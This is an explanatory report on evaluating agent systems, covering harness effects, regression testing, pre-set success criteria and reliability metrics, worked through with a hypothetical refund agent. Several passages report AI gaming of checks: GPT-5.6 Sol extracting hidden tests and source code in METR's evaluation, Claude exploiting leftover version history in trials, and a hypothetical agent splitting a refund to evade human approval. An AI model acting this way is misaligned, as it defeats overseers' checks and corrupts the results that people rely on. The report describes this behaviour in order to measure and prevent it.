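# Evaluating systems built from models, tools and workflows: narrow metrics and regression testing

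## The system under test and the two ways of judging it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies seldom sell a model by itself. They write instructions for it (prompts), connect it to tools such as an order database or a payment service, give it stored data to read, and set the order in which the work has to happen (the workflow). Together, the model and these parts make up an integrated system, which is what a customer deals with.

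Such systems change often, as when a team rewords the instructions, a supplier retires a model, or somebody adds a tool. After each change, the team wants to know how good the new version is and whether it still does what the old version did acceptably. A more capable version can still lose something that customers relied on. Software engineers have used regression testing to guard against that loss for decades. Regression testing is harder for AI systems, partly because the same request can produce different results on different runs.

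### The parts, and why the score belongs to the whole

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) divides an AI agent (a system in which a model calls tools over several steps) into four parts that a team can change. The prompt is the agent's standing instructions. The tools are functions that the model can call by outputting a request in a set format. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The model part includes both the version and its settings, so a team that increases the randomness of the model's output has changed the system, even if the model is the same. The control logic, which Bhardwaj calls orchestration logic, determines what happens next at each point. It includes the workflow (the order of steps, with its hand-offs and human approvals) and the harness (the software that feeds the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results).

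*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, also lists the agent's memory of past exchanges and the knowledge bases it consults. This stored data belongs on the list because it can change even when nobody modifies the agent. For example, if the legal department uploads a new returns policy, the agent may start refusing refunds it used to grant.

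A test score measures all of these parts together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together. Changing the harness can change the score a lot. In September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

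The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the history when a conversation grows long. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every setting. At the max setting, they cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 for the Standard runs.

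| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline figures come from different effort settings, max for the 62.7% and high for the 99.9%. The mismatch doesn't explain the gap, which is 36 points when both use max and 45 when both use high. The harness also changed how much the effort setting mattered, so the measured benefit of extra reasoning differs greatly between the two harnesses, though both measurements are correct. On the Provider Adapter, all six scores lie within about three points of each other. On the Standard harness, they range from 17.5% to 62.7% and don't rise consistently with effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from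 a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort on OpenAI's adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the likely mechanism in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's engineers retained the reasoning and condensed the history, without changing the model. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens (the fragments of text that models produce one at a time). OpenAI benefits from any harness that raises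 its models' scores, but ARC Prize ran the September tests itself and found a gap in the same direction.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how a model performs with its maker's own context management. Neither gives the true score of GPT-6 Astra, and it is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. According to TNW, many press reports, including its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

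The benefit of a good harness also varies between tasks, so one can't subtract a fixed amount from the score to account for it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A company evaluating a product should therefore test the model inside the harness its customers will use. When it compares two versions, it should hold everything constant except the intended change.

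### A refund agent

Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles refunds by chat. The agent has three tools: one looks up an order, one reads the shop's refund policy, and one issues a refund. The policy allows a refund on goods that arrive damaged if the customer writes within 30 days. The workflow lets the agent issue refunds of up to $100 by itself and requires a human employee to approve larger ones.

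A *case* is one test, with a defined input and a defined way to tell success from failure (Anthropic's guide uses the word "task"). For example, a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked last week, and the system succeeds if the shop's database ends up with exactly one $60 refund against that order. Each attempt at a case is a *trial*. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including its messages, tool calls and intermediate results. The *outcome* is the state of the world when the trial ends, which in this example means whether the refund exists. It is useful to distinguish the transcript from the outcome because an agent can tell the customer that the money is on its way when the refund tool returned an error and the database holds no refund.

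A *grader* is whatever scores the trial: code, another model or a person. For the kettle, a few lines of code that query the refund records are enough. In a second case, a customer wants $140 back for a damaged coat, and the agent succeeds only if it issues the refund after an employee approves it. The database may end up with one approval and one refund whichever came first, so the grader has to check their order in the transcript. Anthropic sketches a refund case with several graders. One checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100, and a model scores the replies for empathy and clarity. The case also has a limit of ten turns, and a trial can easily meet most of these requirements and fail one.

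A *metric* is a number that summarises many trials. If the agent handles the kettle properly in 98 trials out of 100, its success rate on that case is 98%. The average cost of a trial and the average time a customer waits are also metrics.

The result was 98 and not 100 on the same input partly because a language model generates text with some randomness. At each step it computes probabilities for the possible next tokens, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In a plain chat, a different draw may only change an adjective, but in an agent it can change which actions are taken. The agent may read the policy before issuing the refund in one trial, but skip it in another and guess at the 30-day limit, and every later step then builds on that guess. Bhardwaj also lists variation in how fast tools respond, the effects of a model's context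 window (the text it can take in at once), and updates to the model. An update that a supplier makes without notice is a change to the system rather than chance, though from the outside it may look like a run of bad luck.

Leftover data is another source of variation, which a team can remove. If the first kettle trial leaves a refund in the test database and nobody resets the database, the agent in the second trial finds that the order has already been refunded and correctly declines to issue another refund. Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment. Its engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking through the version history left by earlier trials.

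### Regression testing

To regress is to return to an earlier, usually worse state. *Test Selection, Minimization, and Prioritization for Regression Testing* (Mathur, 2006), a textbook chapter, describes the standard procedure. A team modifies a released program P into P′. It writes new tests for whatever it has added and reruns old tests to check that what P′ carries over from P still works. These reruns are the regression tests, and they are necessary because fixing one thing can break another. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give a typical example: "I was fixing X, and accidentally broke Y."

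Regression testing is compulsory where failures are expensive. NASA's *SWE-191* requires project managers to use it to show that defects have not entered software that already passed its tests. The international standard quoted in imbus' *regression testing* covers changes to a program's operational environment as well as to the program. That scope suits an agent whose policy documents and supplier can change while the agent itself stays the same.

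The safest procedure is to rerun every test. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, quoted in Simon Fraser University's *Regression Testing*, Fred Brooks says that in theory a team must do this after each fix, but that even an approximation is very costly. Yoo and Harman's *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* surveys decades of attempts to reduce that cost, chiefly by selecting the tests that bear on the modified code. Mathur warns against selecting them by intuition. In his example, a team changes only the withdrawal function of a small banking program. If the team reruns only the withdrawal test, it will probably fail for reasons unrelated to the change, because it assumes a balance left by the deposit test.

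Such shortcuts are even less reliable for an agent, because an engineer can trace which functions call the one she modified but has no comparable way to trace which behaviours depend on a sentence in a prompt. A new line telling the refund agent not to make customers repeat themselves may also stop it from confirming order numbers. The model is often a component that the team neither wrote nor can inspect, and Yoo and Harman single out third-party black boxes as hard to regression-test for that reason. A change to one part therefore requires retesting the whole system, which is also Mathur's rule for ordinary applications.

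Old tests can also become outdated. If the shop raised its approval limit to $150, the coat case, which requires approval at $140, would be wrong, and failing it would not be a regression.

The bigger adjustment concerns what counts as a failure. For ordinary software one run is enough. Write *f*(*x*) for what the old version returns on input *x* and *f*′(*x*) for what the new version returns; if the team meant to leave that behaviour alone and *f*′(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*), something has regressed. An agent defeats this test, since two runs of the *old* version can already disagree. Bhardwaj therefore compares success rates instead of outputs. Let *p*_base be the probability that the old version succeeds and *p*_new the probability that the new one does. A regression has occurred when

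*p*_new < *p*_base − δ

where δ is the drop that the team will tolerate. If the old agent's true rate on the kettle is 98% and δ is 3 points, the new agent has regressed when its true rate lies below 95%. Nobody observes these rates directly. The team estimates them from repeated trials, and when the trials are too few Bhardwaj's verdict is neither pass nor fail but "inconclusive". *AgentAssay* is one author's technical report on his own testing tool, which is a reason for care with its performance claims, but the definition stands without them.

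Kohl and colleagues instead remove the variation by replacing the model with a stand-in that returns pre-written replies. They then check the rest of the system with ordinary pass-or-fail tests. For the refund agent, the stand-in would request a $140 refund for the coat, and the test would pass only if the harness held the payment until an employee approved it. This checks the control logic exactly and uses few resources. It can't replace trials of the whole system, because it doesn't test whether the real model would have read the policy correctly.

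### Capability tests and regression tests

A capability test covers what the system cannot yet do reliably. Anthropic recommends that such tests start with a low pass rate, since a team can't measure improvement on cases that the system already solves. One test for the refund agent might be to calculate the refund for two damaged items in a five-item order bought with a gift card and a discount code. If the agent gets the amount right in 3 trials out of 10 and the next version does so in 8, the agent appears to have improved.

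A regression test covers what the system already does, such as the kettle case, and Anthropic wants its pass rate to be close to 100%. A pass rate of 60% may be respectable on hard capability cases, but on regression cases it would mean that customers with simple, valid claims were not getting their money. Bhardwaj complains that existing evaluation tools measure how good an agent is but do not verify whether it got worse.

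Once the agent handles the gift-card order reliably, Anthropic would have that case "graduate" into the regression suite, the maintained set of cases that the team reruns after every change. Descript, whose agent helps people edit video, runs separate suites for quality and for regressions.

Suppose the shop wants to move its refund agent to a newer model. The team can't check everything, so it picks three metrics beforehand: the share of refund requests the agent resolves, the time per conversation and the cost. A summary figure can stay level while performance on particular jobs gets worse. TNW reported that Astra, when it came out, scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, but did worse on banking support and long-context reasoning. If all three of the shop's metrics improve, what has the team established about the changed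 system, and what could only a broad check of the agent's earlier behaviour find?

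## Setting success criteria before the test

To decide whether the new version should go live, the shop needs a success criterion as well as its three metrics. A success criterion is a rule, written before the test, about which results are good enough. Without one, managers could disagree about whether to release the new version even when they have the same results, for example if the cost falls by a third but the share of requests resolved also falls by one point.

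### What a usable criterion contains

A usable criterion has seven parts. For the refund agent's overall success rate, they might look like this:

| Part | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent pays valid claims and declines invalid ones, as the refund policy requires |
| Cases | Every case in the regression suite |
| Measure | The share of trials that succeed |
| Threshold | At most 2 points below the old version |
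| Number of trials | A fixed number per case, the same for both versions |
| Action on failure | The old version stays in service |
| Amendment | A named employee may change the rule, in a dated note, before the next comparison |

The behaviour needs careful wording. Anthropic considers a case good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on it. "The agent handles late claims well" doesn't meet that standard, because one expert would pass an agent that politely refuses a claim made after 31 days and another would want it to offer a voucher. Graders can also check for things that the instructions leave out. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computing tasks, showed that an agent could fail if a task asked for a script without naming a file location but the tests looked for it in one particular place. To prove that an agent can pass, Anthropic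 recommends writing a reference solution for each case, which is a known answer that passes every grader.

The team also has to decide which behaviours need a criterion. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends separate tests for six kinds of risk: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability when some part changes, and adversarial misuse. Zhou drew the list from earlier literature and from work on one clinical research product, so it is useful as a checklist but may not be complete. For the refund agent, it can help the team identify failures that a resolution rate would not show, such as giving one customer another customer's address.

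The choice of measure can greatly change a score. Suppose the agent's true success rate on the gift-card order is 30%, matching the 3 trials out of 10 that it got right. A team that counts the share of successful trials would report 30%. The chance that at least one of ten trials succeeds (pass@10) is 97%, and the chance that all ten succeed (pass^10) is less than 1 in 100,000. Anthropic recommends the at-least-one measure for tools where a single success is enough, and the all-trials measure for agents that have to be reliable every time. A customer asking for a refund gets one attempt, so pass@10 would greatly overstate this agent's reliability.

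Fixing the number of trials in advance prevents a team from running more until it gets the result it wants. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) used a common statistical test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% to check whether an automated grader was drifting away from human labels, rerunning the test each time a new score arrived. On data where nothing had changed, this procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of runs. This is a single-author preprint, but statisticians have long known about the effect. Repeated checking can also produce false improvements, because a team hoping for one can stop at its first lucky streak. Teams that want to check continuously can use tests designed for it, as Li does, provided they choose the test beforehand.

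The criterion should also state what happens if the system misses the threshold. Otherwise, people will have to negotiate what to do after a miss, perhaps when somebody has already promised a launch date.

### Hard limits and tolerable losses

The shop might accept slightly longer conversations in return for lower costs, but no other improvement would make up for an unapproved $140 refund. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' 2024 study, *Who Validates the Validators?*, similarly distinguished criteria where "you can be okay with failing" from those that "must absolutely pass".

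Anthropic describes three ways to combine graders: require a weighted total to reach a threshold, require every grader to pass, or mix the two. Suppose the shop gave 40 points for paying the right amount, 30 for tone and 30 for getting approval, with a pass mark of 70. An agent that politely paid out $140 for the coat without asking anybody would score 70 and pass. Approval therefore has to be a separate condition that points can't offset, while the shop can weigh tone against speed.

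Even a hard limit can only be tested with a finite number of trials. If the agent skips approval once in every 100 large refunds, a test with 50 such trials will show no violation about 60% of the time. With 300 trials, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 5%. A clean result is evidence that violations are rare, but it can't prove that they never happen. The shop should also have the harness block unapproved payments, and it can check that block exactly with the stand-in model that Kohl and colleagues describe.

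For everything else, the team has to decide how much worse is still acceptable. Statisticians call this amount a non-inferiority margin. Drug trials use one when a new drug has some other advantage, such as a lower price or milder side effects, and needs only to work nearly as well as the old one. The margin is the δ in Bhardwaj's definition of a regression, but the team now has to show that any drop is smaller than δ. Failing to find a drop isn't enough, since a very small test would hardly ever find one. If the margin is 2 points and the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point loss to a 2-point gain, the new version hasn't met the criterion, even though nobody has shown that it got worse.

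Setting the margin means judging how much harm is acceptable. A loss of 2 points means that 20 more customers in every 1,000 get the wrong result, and the shop has to decide whether the benefits of the new version justify that. It can't settle this by copying a number from elsewhere. Li's monitor, for example, allows a fall of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that allowance is meant to absorb error in the estimated baseline and isn't based on how much loss a customer could stand.

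Margins also add up. If each of five releases is 2 points worse than the one before, all five pass but the agent ends up 10 points worse. Comparing each release with a fixed older version as well as the previous one reveals the total decline.

### The refund agent's criteria

Before running the new version, the shop's team writes down and dates these criteria:

- Overall success is at most 2 points below the old version.
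- No slice shows a loss that survives correction for eight slices.
- No refund above $100 goes out without approval in any trial.

The overall margin is tighter than the 3 points allowed earlier for the kettle case because a drop across the whole suite affects far more customers than a drop on one kind of claim.

The team has divided its suite into eight slices, which are groups of related cases (such as claims for damaged goods) whose results it reads separately. The slices need their own criterion because a loss confined to one of them may barely move the overall rate. When Li simulated a mild decline in quality within a single topic, a monitor that pooled all topics missed it at all three sampling rates tried, but a monitor that followed each topic separately detected it.

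Checking eight results instead of one creates more opportunities for a false alarm. If nothing has changed and each slice has an independent 5% chance of showing a loss by luck, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by eight. Testing each slice at the resulting 0.625% keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below. Li corrects for the number of groups in the same way. The stricter threshold makes a small but real loss in one slice harder to establish, and only more trials can restore that sensitivity.

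The new agent must meet the approval criterion regardless of how the old version performed. If the old agent also skipped approvals, the shop needs to fix both.

The team also records time and cost, since they may be the reason for wanting the new model. But neither is on the list, and a saving on either can't make up for failing a criterion.

### Why the rules come before the results

Suppose the team writes no criteria and measures 20 things. Suppose also that the new version is no better than the old one on any of them, and that each measurement independently has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that none of the 20 shows a false improvement is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. A team that looks through the results for good news will usually find some, and it can then sincerely argue that the metric that improved mattered most.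 If the team had named three metrics beforehand and ignored the rest, the chance of at least one false improvement would have been 14%.

Real metrics are seldom independent (longer conversations usually cost more, for example), so the exact figure will differ from 64%. The problem remains for any team that chooses its metric after seeing the numbers. Choosing early doesn't guarantee a good choice, since the system can fail in a way that none of the metrics measure.

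The same freedom exists within a single metric. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

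METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several informative long tasks then have no data. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. All three calculations use the same model and collected data, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest.

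Anyone who chose the rule after seeing those figures could present GPT-5.6 Sol as fairly ordinary or as a huge leap. METR already had a standard rule, so readers could tell which figure was comparable with its earlier results, and it published the alternatives as well. Even so, METR considers none of the three figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

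Deciding what counts as cheating can be hard. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking case in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The attempt failed under the written rules, but Anthropic thinks the solution was better for the user. An airline might disagree. Whoever writes the criterion should decide how to score loopholes before the test.

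### Two legal forms of the same idea

The EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk AI systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 9*, text as amended up to 27 July 2026). They must do this before putting the system on the market or into service, and during development where appropriate. The article contains no numbers, so providers have to choose and defend their own. It also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. This is close to a hard limit, because a good average can't make up for one hazard that is still too dangerous.

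These obligations don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. The original date was 2 August 2026. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk categories anyway.

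Article 9 itself doesn't set out what a provider must do after missing a threshold. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more complete approach for medical devices. A manufacturer generally needs a new marketing submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which manufacturers expect to keep improving. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review planned changes in advance, along with the tests they must pass. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

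The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three documents. The first describes each intended change. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce the changes, including acceptance criteria defined in advance. The third, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks. The FDA wants the plan to contain only a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a specific performance evaluation. The August 2025 edition keeps this structure. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk confirm that changes covered by a plan still need no new application.

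Under the FDA's guidance, a change that misses its performance criteria can count as a deviation from the authorised plan. A manufacturer that still wants to make a significant change would probably need a new submission first. A deviation generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, which can lead to seizure or an injunction. The manufacturer can't simply relax the criteria, because changing the plan also generally requires FDA review. The agency asks for a summary of what changed and, where practicable, a version with tracked changes. The guidance is not binding in itself, but it rests on statutes and regulations that are.

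A shop doesn't need such a heavy process for its refund agent, but it can still use the version number, the tracked changes and the rule that nobody edits the acceptance criteria before a pending change has been tested against them.

### When people discover their criteria while grading

The main objection to setting criteria first is that people often don't know what they want until they see what a system produces. Shankar and colleagues saw this in nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades from the user, and searches for automatic checks that agree with those grades. In the standard exercise, a model had to pick out well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them had first insisted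 that every extracted entity be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most were.

Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade outputs to work out their criteria. The researchers argue that more time might not have helped, because people were adapting their standards to the particular outputs they saw. A new model that produces new kinds of output could start the process again.

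The study was small, with nine people recruited through Twitter who had at most 40 minutes each, and the model they graded, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is long out of date. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) later observed 12 people with experience of automated grading in companies as they scored essays, product listings, CVs or patients for triage. These participants also found their criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be exhaustive. Shankar worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent replication.

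Criteria can also grow when software proposes them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that criteria drawn up during a model's training expanded as new errors appeared, for example to include a rule against needlessly long lists. *RubricCraft* (2026), which builds on the work on criteria drift, tests written rubrics themselves by measuring how often they pass bad answers and fail good ones.

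The objection is right about how people learn what they want, but that doesn't justify changing the rules in the middle of a comparison. If a grader applies the strict proper-noun rule to the old version, reads the new version's outputs, and then relaxes the rule from "all" to "most", the new version may pass with the same faults that made the old one fail. Even if the grader then applies the relaxed rule to both versions, the new version's outputs prompted the change, so the rule may still favour them.

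Dated amendments let a team learn without this distortion. The team finishes the current comparison under the rules it started with. Before the next comparison starts, it records what it wants to change, why, who approved the change and when. It then grades both versions under the amended rule. Shankar and colleagues point to a similar practice among teachers, who revise their marking schemes as they discover common mistakes and then regrade the earlier papers.

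Suppose an employee reading transcripts finds that the new agent refunded the $140 coat in two payments of $70. Neither payment exceeded $100, so the agent met the approval criterion as written but still avoided the approval rule. The team changes the criterion so that the limit applies to the total refunded on an order. When it regrades the old version's stored transcripts, it may find that the old agent also split refunds. In that case, the new version hasn't regressed on this point, and both versions need fixing.

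The shop can do some of this learning before the first comparison, because it already has transcripts from the old version. One participant in the EvalGen study thought the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. But Anthropic warns that teams that wait too long end up reverse-engineering their success criteria from a live system, and they can then mistake the old agent's habits for requirements. The transcripts are useful for finding ways the agent can go wrong, but the refund policy has to determine what is right. A new model will also make mistakes that the old one never made, so the shop will always have to amend some criteria later.

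The shop can keep to the original rules without releasing the agent that splits refunds, because whoever has the authority to stop a release can hold back a version that met every written criterion.

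## How a system can pass its chosen metrics and get worse

Suppose the shop's new refund agent stops reading the refund policy and pays every claim. It resolves more requests because it never turns anybody down, and its conversations get shorter and cheaper. All three of the shop's chosen metrics have improved, but the shop is now refunding customers who write months after the 30-day limit.

The written success criteria would catch that agent, as long as the suite contains some invalid claims. Other losses are harder to catch. Sometimes nobody measures the quality that suffers, or a gain elsewhere cancels the loss in an average. People or a training process may optimize a number that was only a proxy for the real goal. Several changes that each look harmless can also do damage together. The remedy depends on whether the team had too few metrics, had the wrong ones, or trusted the metrics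 over evidence of the problem.

### Qualities that nobody measured

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project as a pull request, and a maintainer (somebody responsible for the project) decides whether to merge it. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, uses automated tests instead of a maintainer to judge each change. The tests check whether the code works, but a maintainer also cares whether other people can read it and build on it.

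METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original developers spent on an average task.

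Four submissions is a tiny sample, and METR's staff didn't maintain either project. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one, and they would have rejected about half of the AI submissions that passed the tests.

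That figure is already adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance was on average 24 points below the test score, compared with 35 points before it.

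The results for individual models matter more to somebody choosing between two versions. Claude Opus 4 produced 60 patches that passed the tests, and GPT-5 produced 61. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than the Anthropic models, so a team looking only at test results would wrongly conclude that the two were interchangeable. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of patches passing the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed, because much of the work that had previously failed the tests now failed on quality.

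METR doesn't conclude that these models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems, and newer models may do better. The study also used only one harness.

The fault here was having too few metrics. The tests were a reasonable measure of whether the code worked, although OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests taken from pull requests can also be too strict. Part of the gap is easy to close because ordinary software can check formatting, but somebody still has to read the documentation. The shop's query on its refund records has a similar gap, since it can't detect a false promise about when the money will arrive.

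### Losses that disappear in an average

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests, and 50 of them are for more than $100.

| Requests | Old version handles correctly | New version handles correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 950 of up to $100 | 900 | 930 |
| 50 above $100 | 45 | 25 |
| All 1,000 | 945 | 955 |

Overall success rises from 94.5% to 95.5%, so the new version comfortably meets the shop's overall criterion, but success on large refunds falls from 90% to 50%. The new version would fail the shop's criterion for slices if large refunds are one of the slices. If success had instead fallen for customers who write in Spanish, and nobody had made them a separate slice, the new version could have met both criteria. The totals also don't show negative flips, which are individual cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

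An average over repeated trials loses information too. Imagine two agents that each succeed 60% of the time on ten tasks. The first always solves the same six tasks and fails the other four. The second solves each task three times out of five. A shop could send the first agent's four failed tasks to an employee, but it couldn't predict which customers would get wrong answers from the second.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference with a score called outcome consistency:

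*C*_out = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p*_t − 1)²

Here *T* is the number of tasks, *p*_t is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task *t*, and the sum covers all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when an agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². The first agent above has *p*_t = 1 on six tasks and 0 on four, so it scores 1. The second has *p*_t = 0.6 on every task and scores 0.04.

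An agent that fails every time also scores 1 for outcome consistency, so the score means little without accuracy. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, lists one agent with 16.7% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.80, and another with 50.3% accuracy and an outcome consistency of only 0.55.

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in the study, which Rabanser and colleagues group into four dimensions:

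| Dimension | What the metrics cover | A matching question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and resources used across repeated runs | Does the same claim get the same answer tomorrow? |
| Robustness | Tool failures, changed data formats, and reworded instructions | Does it still work if the order database times out? |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining the two | Is it less confident about the claims it gets wrong? |
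| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Does it pay the wrong amount, and how wrong? |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They ran every task five times and set the temperature to zero where they could. GAIA has 165 tasks involving web research, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest.

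Accuracy rose steadily from older models to newer ones, but reliability rose much less. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely changed on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers paraphrased the instructions. On τ-bench, every model's most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

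In the Princeton tracker, the most accurate agent scores 80.0% on accuracy and 0.77 on consistency, while the most reliable agent scores 74.6% and 0.82. A company that upgraded from the most reliable agent to the most accurate one would gain about five points of accuracy but might get less consistent behavior. Differences this small could be partly noise.

Reliability varies less than accuracy across the 15 agents, but comparing the raw ranges overstates the difference. Accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, so reliability starts much closer to its ceiling. From the lowest score to the highest, the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by 76% for accuracy and 58% for reliability. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that progress on reliability can be slower than progress on accuracy without being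 slow. A straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't believe this projection, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

Safety is left out of the overall average because averaging would almost completely hide rare but grave violations, and the same reasoning applies to the shop. The study's safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, with severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a grave violation in 1 task out of 100 therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a trivial one in 4 tasks out of 100. Rabanser and colleagues treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, much as the shop does with unapproved refunds.

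The study used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and a single harness for each. A language model judged the safety violations and may have judged some wrongly. Others might reasonably choose different metrics or weights. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which may make the agents look more reliable than they are at the settings companies use.

Even a carefully chosen metric can still be wrong. The team settled its list of metrics before running any experiments so that its expectations couldn't influence the choice, but its original formula for outcome consistency contained an error, which four outside readers pointed out. With five runs per task, the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so a task with four successes scored 0 instead of the correct 0.36.

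Evaluations usually report a single success rate, which is again too few metrics. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, similarly argue that average accuracy measures what a system can do but not whether it will work dependably. Using twelve metrics helps only if someone looks at each one separately, because the overall reliability score is also an average and can hide a loss.

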